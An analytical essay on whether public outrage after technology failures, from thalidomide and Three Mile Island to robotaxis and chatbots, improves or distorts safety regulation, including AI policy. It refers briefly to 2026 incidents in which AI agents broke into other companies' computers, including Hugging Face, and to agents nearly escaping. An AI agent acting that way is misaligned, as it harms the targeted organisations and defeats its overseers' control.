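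Databases built from news also reflect journalists' priorities. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between 2022 and 2024. Broad harms to society were the most commonly covered of six types of risk, followed by legal and rights problems, and existential risks came fifth. The balance varied with the outlet's politics, so whether a failure enters a database may depend partly on which newspapers cover it.

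### Scandals, distrust and the missing panic over ChatGPT

The survey by Culpepper and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that prior distrust makes people react more strongly. They measured people's anger at technology companies at least ten days before showing them the article about Cambridge Analytica. The article raised support for regulation by 0.32 points on a five-point scale among people who had not been very angry beforehand, but by only 0.13 points among those who had. Support may have risen less in the angry group because many of them probably wanted more regulation already.

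Distrust could still make a scandal more likely to break out. Culpepper and colleagues cite the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who found that scandals about presidents and governors are more likely when their approval ratings are low. Opponents risk less by pressing an accusation against an unpopular leader. The same may be true of an unpopular technology company, although Culpepper and colleagues did not study which corporate scandals catch on.

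The survey also suggests that a scandal can make more people care about regulation. Readers who became more interested in regulating technology had previously shown little intention of taking political action on it, and they trusted the government less than other readers did. After reading the article, they were more willing to sign a petition or contact a politician. Such intentions rose across the whole sample, but the increases in France and Britain were too small to rule out chance. Intending to sign a petition also takes much less commitment than campaigning for a year.

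ChatGPT is a useful comparison because it was new and widely discussed. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed a panel of Dutch adults through 2023 and used software to analyse 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October. They expected coverage to grow and become more negative, and public opinion to follow.

In the first survey analysed, from January and February, 56% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT. News coverage rose and then declined. Its overall tone showed no trend, though the share of negative sentences fell. Over the year, people came to expect ChatGPT to have a slightly smaller and slightly better effect on society. People who saw more coverage heard about ChatGPT sooner, but the coverage did not measurably change their opinion of it.

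The study's panel shrank from 1,212 usable respondents to 750, and people who dropped out may differ from those who stayed. The survey asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, which doesn't measure hostility towards anyone. It also ended a year before the first lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The study is still good evidence that a new technology and heavy news coverage are not enough to cause a panic, even in a country that had just been through the benefits scandal. In 2023 the Dutch public had no well-known victim of ChatGPT and no cover-up to be angry about.

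### Serious failures that drew little anger

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system to detect unemployment benefit fraud and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. It seized wages and tax refunds and demanded heavy penalties. The harm closely resembled that of the Dutch scandal, but no government fell, and few people outside Michigan heard about it. The state eventually settled for $20 million.

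Richards and colleagues found several similar failures that drew less attention. In Chicago, a man spent almost a year in jail on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. In Detroit, three false arrests and a successful lawsuit led the police to change how they used facial recognition, but they kept using it. The change in Detroit was the only response they found among the typical incidents in which a government's use of AI harmed the public. Software that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer replied that hospitals could adjust it.

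Polio vaccine was also contaminated with the monkey virus SV40, which drew less attention than the Cutter incident. Later studies were mostly reassuring, but nobody could have known at the time that they would be.

In Michigan, Chicago and Detroit, the authorities had accused the victims of wrongdoing, and much of the public may have assumed they were guilty, as many Dutch people assumed about the parents until 2019. Children may have such an effect on legislators because nobody suspects them of causing their own misfortune. The failures in those three places also came to light one person at a time, and the sepsis errors were visible only in statistics.

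Picking out a few quiet failures is no more scientific than picking out seven famous ones. With seven cases and ten factors, many explanations fit equally well, so anyone looking for a pattern will find one. The famous cases were also included only because they had set off a lasting reaction.

### A tentative ranking

The evidence supports roughly this order, from the strongest predictor to the weakest:

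1. Signs that people in charge knew about the problem and hid it or carried on. The contrast between Cruise and Uber supports this, as do the Dutch scandal and Sandman's experiments on distrust.
2. Victims whom the public considers innocent. Their number matters much less.
3. Campaigners with access to a court or a parliament, where they can keep producing new documents. This probably affects how long a reaction lasts more than whether it starts.
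4. Harm that outsiders can see or reproduce, which mainly affects how quickly the reaction starts.
5. Prior distrust of the company or the authorities. It was present in most of the cases, but the one relevant survey experiment gives it only indirect support.
6. The number of people hurt, the novelty of the technology and the presence of a company to blame. Each of these is common among failures that faded.

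The list leaves out whether a remedy was ready because that predicts whether anger leads to a law rather than whether people get angry. The top two rankings are the best supported, though even they depend on a few comparisons. The order of the third to fifth factors could easily change.

To test the ranking, researchers would need a list of failures that does not depend on publicity, such as the crash reports that American companies have had to file since 2021. They could record each crash's features without looking at the news, then follow coverage and political action for a year. There are probably too few serious crashes to test every factor, so they would also need similar lists from medicine or public benefits.

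An experiment could test the same ideas with better control. Researchers could write several versions of one realistic news article, randomly varying whether the company hid the failure, whether the victim was a child, and whether a person or a machine made the decision. They would have to question the readers again after six months to see whether the reaction lasted. If readers of the cover-up version were no angrier than other readers by then, the idea that cover-ups make anger last would be in doubt.

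## Whether outrage makes safety policy better or worse

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to the main policy response in each of the seven cases. Vaccines have two rows because the 1955 testing rules followed a proven failure, while the 1986 Act followed a scare that later studies did not confirm. The MMR scare has no row because it changed what British parents did but left the law much as it was. "Disputed" marks answers on which informed people still disagree.

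| Response | Did it address the cause? | Was it proportionate? | What did it displace? | Did it last? | Could it be corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine testing rules, 1955 | Yes, with tests for live virus during production | Yes, since one bad lot could paralyse children | Some weeks of vaccination | Yes | Yes, regulators later added tests for SV40 |
| US vaccine injury Act, 1986 | Partly: it dealt with lawsuits and shortages | Disputed: it pays some families whom no vaccine harmed | Most lawsuits against manufacturers | Yes | Yes, the government narrowed the injury table in 1995 |
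| EU rules on GM food | Disputed: labels gave shoppers a choice, but safety tests did nothing about corporate power | Disputed: nobody has confirmed an injury | Field trials and research | Yes, for over 20 years | Slowly: the gene-editing law took eight years |
| California's robotaxi suspensions and 2026 rules | Partly: better on emergency access than on concealment | Mostly, as the DMV acts company by company | Disputed: fewer Waymo rides may mean more crashes by human drivers | Too early for the 2026 rules | Yes, the DMV can now restrict a fleet without suspending it |
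| Dutch reforms from 2019 | Yes for repayments, weakly for algorithms | Disputed for the compensation | Faster help for the parents who lost most | Yes, so far | Poorly: ministers feared accusing parents again |
| California's chatbot laws | The 2025 law weakly, Adam's Law mostly | Disputed: nobody knows the size of the risk | Support for some isolated teenagers | Too early | Yes, legislators replaced part of the first law within a year |
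| EU ban on nudification | Mostly, though it omits bikini pictures of adults | Probably | Disputed: critics suspect it eased the delay of other duties | Too early | Too early |
| US response to the AI break-ins | Barely: audits and a voluntary commitment, but no law | Too early | Unknown | Uncertain, as a president can end the audits | Easily, including by dropping it |

The Public Health Service rewrote its polio vaccine tests within about a month, which was one of the fastest responses and the one that best fitted its failure. The EU took years over GM rules that only partly matched the complaints. Haste alone therefore doesn't explain bad policy. Knowing the cause probably matters more, and in 1955 the cause was unusually easy to find. The entries on displacement have the weakest support, because nobody records the rules that officials never got round to writing.

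### The case against anger as a guide

In 1993, the year before he joined the US Supreme Court, Stephen Breyer argued that public alarm was steering regulators towards the wrong risks. Zubler (1994) retells an example in a review of Breyer's book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. At a toxic waste dump in a New Hampshire swamp, where no children ate dirt, an extra $9.3 million was spent to make the soil clean enough for children to eat some of it on 245 days a year instead of 70.

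Breyer thought that publicity largely decided which hazards regulators took up. In 1990 the EPA's science advisers compared expert opinion with the public's. The public worried a great deal about industrial pollution of rivers and very little about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and the experts put them the other way round. Spending was just as uneven. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, and one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. (Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, later showed that some of the most extreme figures in tables of this kind came from rules the government had never adopted, or from heavily discounting lives saved in the future.)

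In Breyer's vicious circle, a frightened public presses Congress, which writes strict and inconsistent laws. Scientists cannot settle how dangerous a chemical is, so officials rely on assumptions that look arbitrary. People then trust the officials less and become more frightened. Breyer wanted to break the circle with a small group of experienced civil servants who would set priorities across the whole government. Joseph Biden, who chaired his confirmation hearings, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Zubler accepted the economics but thought Breyer was too ready to decide for people who could judge for themselves, since studies had found that workers estimate the dangers of their jobs fairly accurately. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, a paper published by Brookings, an American think tank, argues that most such reforms conflict with democratic responsiveness, the principle that elected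 officials care about most. It concludes that the only plausible remedy is to give agencies enough resources to influence the public agenda themselves.

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people would typically pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only about $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay about $1 and $18. An angry or frightened public may therefore demand much the same law against a remote danger as against a likely one. One of Sunstein's examples is the demand for labels on GM food.

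Sunstein's argument applies only where someone can estimate the probability of harm, a limit that matters a great deal for new technology. Where no one can, he notes, people might do well to concentrate on the worst case. Experts can estimate the risk from radon, but their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so widely that it is hard to say what the public is neglecting.

Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, who study regulation, focus more on whether people identify the cause of a disaster correctly. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* summarises a chapter they wrote after the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and an explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia. They found that critics and lawmakers usually blame regulation before the facts are complete, and that some use the disaster to pass pet projects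 that had stalled. But a disaster doesn't prove that the rules had failed. Only a ban removes all the risk of drilling for oil, so a country that allows drilling will sometimes have a spill even under good rules.

This warning is sound for single accidents but less useful as a guide to what is usually true. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that reviews after a crisis too often find that policy had not allowed for extreme events. The levees in New Orleans, for example, had been built for "standard" hurricanes before Hurricane Katrina. Hindsight makes any earlier rule look weak, but it can hardly account for a levee designed without the worst storms in mind.

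### What anger adds

A safety rule usually costs a few companies a lot and helps millions of people a little, so the companies lobby against it while most of the people it would help don't notice. Public anger can reverse this for a while. In 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a critic of its cars. Both houses of Congress unanimously passed a vehicle safety law that summer. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) describes how safety policy then changed. It had tried to prevent collisions, mostly by improving roads and drivers, but now it assumed that some would happen anyway and required manufacturers to protect the people inside the car, with seat belts and later airbags.

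Public anger doesn't always secure the safety rules in a bill, even when the bill passes. It got Senate Bill 243 through the California legislature in 2025, but without the bill's audits or its rule on addictive rewards. The industry was reading the amendments, while the public was following only whether the bill passed.

Public anger also brings out facts that companies and governments would rather keep to themselves. Dutch officials released the most damaging documents only after years of questions from parliament and the press, and Brian Deer began reporting on Wakefield when MMR was already a national controversy. A cost-benefit analysis uses the data officials have, so it cannot account for a risk that a company has hidden from them. But people can just as easily become angry over a false accusation of concealment, as they did with MMR.

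The deepest disagreement is over what emotion contributes to judgements of risk. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, accepts the evidence that feelings shape how people see risk but rejects Sunstein's reading of it. Sunstein treats feeling as a quick and unreliable substitute for calculation, so he thinks the law should leave decisions to experts insulated from politics. Kahan thinks people are often judging what an activity means and whether tolerating it fits their values. Drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, he treats anger as the accurate response to an act that shows insufficient respect, which someone who felt nothing would not fully grasp. On this view, emotional judgements should sometimes carry weight in law, and education and debate can improve them.

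The Dutch case supports Kahan. Using nationality to choose which parents to check was wrong, whatever share of the financial harm it caused, and measuring only the financial harm would miss that. The GM food case is harder to reconcile with his view. Many Europeans objected to having no say over what they ate, which is a reasonable complaint about values, but the moratorium imposed that judgement on people who didn't share it. Kahan's theory explains that such disputes are bitter because a law that affirms one group's values can insult another's, but he offers no simple rule for deciding between them.

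### Three laws made after a crisis

#### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around 1960. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. But an American company had sent more than 2.5 million tablets for trials to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients.

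Senator Estes Kefauver had a drug bill ready, intended mainly to lower prices. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, recounts that the bill lacked support in the Senate until the thalidomide disaster, and that Congress passed a revised version in October 1962 without most of the price provisions. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They had to give the FDA animal results and a testing plan before trying a drug on people, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if the FDA didn't reject them within 60 days.

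The requirement to prove that drugs work had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and critics often consider only that requirement. But the controls on human trials directly addressed what had gone wrong in the United States, where a company had distributed millions of doses of an untested drug.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the classic attack on the 1962 amendments. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), a sympathetic account, gives his main figures. Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 to 16 a year. He thought it had kept out few useless ones, because drugs that experts rated ineffective were rare before 1962 and their share of sales did not fall afterwards. He estimated that the net cost to patients was similar to a 5–10% tax on their prescription spending.

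The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, and later that scientists were running out of easy discoveries everywhere. Others pointed out that thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found little support for the FDA's first reply, since most lists of important drugs also showed a decline. But they thought Peltzman had made a serious mistake by predicting the number of new drugs from trends in demand before 1962, then blaming the law for the whole shortfall.

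Grabowski and colleagues estimated the effect of the 1962 US drug amendments by comparing the United States with Britain, which had a similar industry and much looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something other than the American law also had a large effect. They estimated that the amendments at least doubled the cost of a new drug, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. Britain had also begun to review drugs for safety after thalidomide, so their method may understate the effect of regulation.

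Neither study valued the benefits fairly. The 1962 law also made the FDA reassess drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, a far larger share than one would expect from Peltzman's figures. The two shares are not quite comparable, because Peltzman counted new chemical compounds and many of the rejected products were mixtures of old ones, but people had been paying for those mixtures too.

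More recent critics go further. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched animal testing, although thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats or mice. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* puts the cost of a new drug today at probably $8 billion or more. That figure continues a long rise in costs, and a law from 1962 cannot easily explain why the rise was still accelerating fifty years later.

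Congress took decades to correct the law. It created incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases in 1983, made it easier to sell generic copies in 1984, funded faster reviews in 1992 and dropped the requirement for animal tests in 2022. According to Mulligan, Peltzman's paper influenced several administrations. Patients who could not get a drug in the meantime were hard to identify, and they had no equivalent of the thalidomide children to bring their case to the public.

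#### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry

In response to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules and inspections. The companies that ran reactors also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) closely followed what investigators found about the Three Mile Island accident. President Carter's commission reported after about six months that the basic problems lay with people, including poorly trained operators and a regulator preoccupied with equipment. INPO sent teams of experienced staff to each plant, graded it in private and showed the grades to the heads of all the companies together. The industry's insurer also considered the grades. Joseph Rees, who studied the system in the 1990s, titled his book *Hostages of Each Other* because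 another accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s.

The regulator was also tightening its rules in those years, so INPO was only partly responsible for the gains. INPO also missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor. Few industries share the conditions INPO worked under. The power companies mostly didn't compete for customers, a strict regulator backed INPO, and the companies had all just seen what one accident could do. AI companies share at most the last of these conditions.

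AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research group's list of past technology scares, notes that regulation was already increasing before the Three Mile Island accident and that companies had cancelled many planned nuclear plants. The accident sped up a decline that had already begun. It did too little harm to measure, but the stricter rules that followed led to harm that nuclear regulators didn't have to consider. Edson Severnini (2017) studied the Tennessee Valley, where reactors closed in the 1980s under the tougher inspections and coal plants made up the electricity. Babies were about 134 grams lighter at birth in the places where coal pollution rose most.

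#### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted a larger accounting fraud the following June. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The Act created a public board to oversee auditors, who until then had largely policed themselves. It also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and required companies to report on their internal financial controls.

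Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "quack corporate governance" in 2005. She reviewed existing research on several of the Act's main requirements and found that most of it gave no reason to expect them to work. Supporters had been promoting many of these requirements for years. Congress hardly discussed the evidence, because it was an election year, the stock market was falling, and nobody wanted to be seen delaying. This closely matches what Carrigan and Coglianese describe.

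Later evidence is slightly more favorable to the Act. The rule on internal controls initially exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, so Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below that line. Those just above it reported their earnings more cautiously, but they paid much more for audits and lost market value. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that financial reporting had improved since 2002, that costs had fallen over time and weighed most on small companies, and that nobody could say with confidence whether the Act was worth it overall.

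Regulators eased the audit standard in 2007, and Congress permanently exempted small companies from its most expensive part in 2010. These changes came much faster than those to the drug law because companies knew what they were paying and could complain, while patients could not know they were missing a drug that nobody had developed. All three responses added requirements that went beyond the failure, but each also fixed a real problem, and the part that best fit the failure addressed a fault that investigators had already identified.

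### Present harms and catastrophic risks from AI

Some people who work on catastrophic AI risk worry that anger about deepfakes and chatbots uses up the public's patience and legislators' time. Some who work on present harms worry that talk of extinction makes bias and fraud seem trivial. Both groups assume that attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other.

The best evidence on opinion comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), who ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about that threat but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The participants did not have to choose how to spend a budget, however. The results also address the worry that attention to future threats distracts from present harms better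 than they address the reverse. There seems to be no equivalent experiment in which people read about a teenager's suicide and then rate the danger of losing control of AI.

Legislative records suggest that concern about present harms and concern about catastrophic ones have helped each other at least as often as they have competed. California passed its law on frontier models and its first chatbot law within weeks of each other in 2025. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act and a bill to have the government test advanced AI for loss of control. Anger about present harms also helped protect the frontier laws that California and New York passed later in 2025. A proposed federal ban on state AI laws would have impeded them, but it collapsed that July, partly because Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected.

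Congress is the counterexample, since it passed the Take It Down Act and no legislation on frontier models. But the federal chatbot bills also stalled, so they are unlikely to have displaced the frontier bills.

Competition is more likely over money and staff. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues report in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An office that small has to choose which risks to work on. In February 2025 the British government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which moved effort away from some present harms but not all of them. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) describes a conference panel where Andrew Strait, who leads the institute's work on societal resilience,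 called for research into how often children ask chatbots about self-harm. No government seems to publish its AI safety spending in a form that separates the two kinds of risk, so nobody can say whether spending on one has grown at the other's expense.

### The debate over warning shots

Marius Hobbhahn called the 2026 break-ins warning shots in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts quotes a much stricter definition, under which a warning shot is itself a global catastrophe. AI has never caused one by that definition, and waiting for one would be dangerous. AI Impacts therefore prefers "warning sign", which covers any event that raises concern.

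AI Impacts' list of past warning signs shows how loosely policy follows harm. The Three Mile Island accident hurt almost nobody, but it helped stop the nuclear industry from growing. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led within two years to a treaty on the chemicals that caused it, partly because manufacturers could make substitutes. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetic modification, but AI Impacts counts it among the causes of Europe's moratorium on new genetically modified crops. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and many suspect that it escaped from a laboratory, but by 2023 it had led to no major change in the rules on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The US government restricted funding for such research only in May 2025. AI Impacts compiled the list quickly and says its confidence in the examples varies. The list also describes the European moratorium as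 still in force, though the moratorium formally ended in 2004.

Some AI safety advocates conclude that they should prepare policies now and use each new incident to promote the policies it supports. They argue that people accept the burdens of a safety measure when they have felt the problem themselves. Proposals to screen orders for synthetic DNA have had wide support for years but little success in Congress, because no terrorist has yet exploited the lack of screening. The advocates believe demand for new rules would have been much stronger if OpenAI's agents had shut down a hospital or an airport instead of breaking into Hugging Face. They also want to explain incidents in terms that would persuade a national security official with no technical background.

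Their account of politics is realistic, and publicising a true incident is legitimate. Sunstein himself writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminding people of real failures can stop them from neglecting a risk. The problem is choosing incidents for their usefulness. Kefauver used thalidomide this way, and the country got a rule on drug effectiveness that thalidomide gave no reason for. An advocate who has already chosen a policy has little incentive to mention that it would not have prevented the incident. Opponents will mention it, and then they can dismiss the danger along with the policy, which is roughly what David Sacks did in September.

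False alarms are a related danger. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where forecasters had issued more false warnings. A failed warning about AI might have a similar effect, but the comparison isn't exact, because people learn within an hour whether a tornado has come, while a warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years can't be shown to be false until the ten years are over. People who warn about AI are more likely to lose credibility by presenting each small incident as the start of a catastrophe.

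Polarisation could do more lasting damage. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) found the parties less divided over technology than over most subjects, and the polls of autumn 2026 mostly agree. But American opinion on vaccines was also less partisan before COVID-19. Kahan's theory suggests that once a view about a risk shows which side a person is on, new evidence changes few minds. Trump's description of AI danger as a "hoax" could have made opinions about AI risk a sign of party loyalty, but several Republicans openly disagreed, which suggests that it hasn't so far.

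A warning can also make safety policy worse. AI Impacts lists the "Sputnik moment", when a country realises that a rival has an ability it lacks and hurries to catch up. When an agent breaks into other companies' computers, some officials see a safety failure, but others see a weapon they want. Even governments that agree on the danger may not trust each other enough to slow down together.

### Making reactions more accurate

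Drafting laws before a crisis is the easiest improvement. Britain had already passed a law against creating fake intimate images when the Grok scandal began, which shows how much time this can save. But a draft can miss failures its writers did not imagine. Testing it against past incidents can reveal these gaps before the next crisis. For example, it would show that a licence for releasing models would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

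Independent investigation is most useful for finding out why an accident happened. Lupo warns that searching for someone to blame distorts information and hides ways to prevent the next accident. Aviation investigators use the Swiss cheese model, in which a disaster happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. The Tempe crash fits this model well. There were holes in Uber's software, its braking settings, its supervision of the operator and Arizona's oversight, and blaming the operator alone fixes none of them.

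The drawback is that investigations take time. The NTSB took a year and a half to investigate the Tempe crash, and most people had stopped paying attention long before it finished. Carter's commission on Three Mile Island took six months, which suggests that investigators can work to a political timetable if they have enough staff and the power to demand documents. No American agency yet has a permanent mandate to investigate AI failures, and most of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins came from the companies responsible for them.

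Regular incident reports would make policy depend less on whichever failure becomes famous. Gailmard and colleagues propose adverse event reporting for AI, modelled on the systems for medicines and transport. The law would specify which events companies must report, what the reports must include, how soon they are due, who sees them, and what happens if companies fail to report. The researchers recommend requiring reports only of severe, narrowly defined events and inviting voluntary reports of everything else. They argue that broader requirements would either discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm regulators with poor data.

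Experience with vaccines supports incident reporting, since reports from doctors and patients first drew attention to the fault in RotaShield. California's law on frontier models shows the risk of defining a reportable incident too narrowly, because it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Near misses are the obvious gap in reporting. American aviation deals with them by protecting pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations from most penalties, and NASA, which can't punish anyone, collects the reports. An AI company would need similar protection before it volunteered that its agents had nearly escaped. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended sharing information about security threats, but not a full reporting system. Even a good reporting system can't establish causes by itself, and a famous case will prompt many similar reports, so regulators would need staff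 to investigate them.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarises Romano's argument that laws made in a hurry should have expiry dates, giving lawmakers a second chance to "get it right" once people have calmed down. This is attractive for financial rules, since the companies that pay for them will make sure that somebody reviews them. It is riskier for safety rules because, as Downs's cycle suggests, the public has usually lost interest by the expiry date, while the industry is still paying attention. In July 2023 Congress let its programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapse, largely because one senator objected to renewing it quickly, although nobody had shown that the danger was over.

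Lawmakers can require a review of a safety law while leaving it in force, but agencies are usually reluctant to criticise their own rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* (2016) agrees with the lawyer Reeve Bull that such reviews may be the best way to remove rules against small but well-publicised risks, but warns that they face many obstacles. The European Commission missed its 2025 review of the AI Act's banned uses without penalty, a few months before Grok began producing undressed images of people on X.
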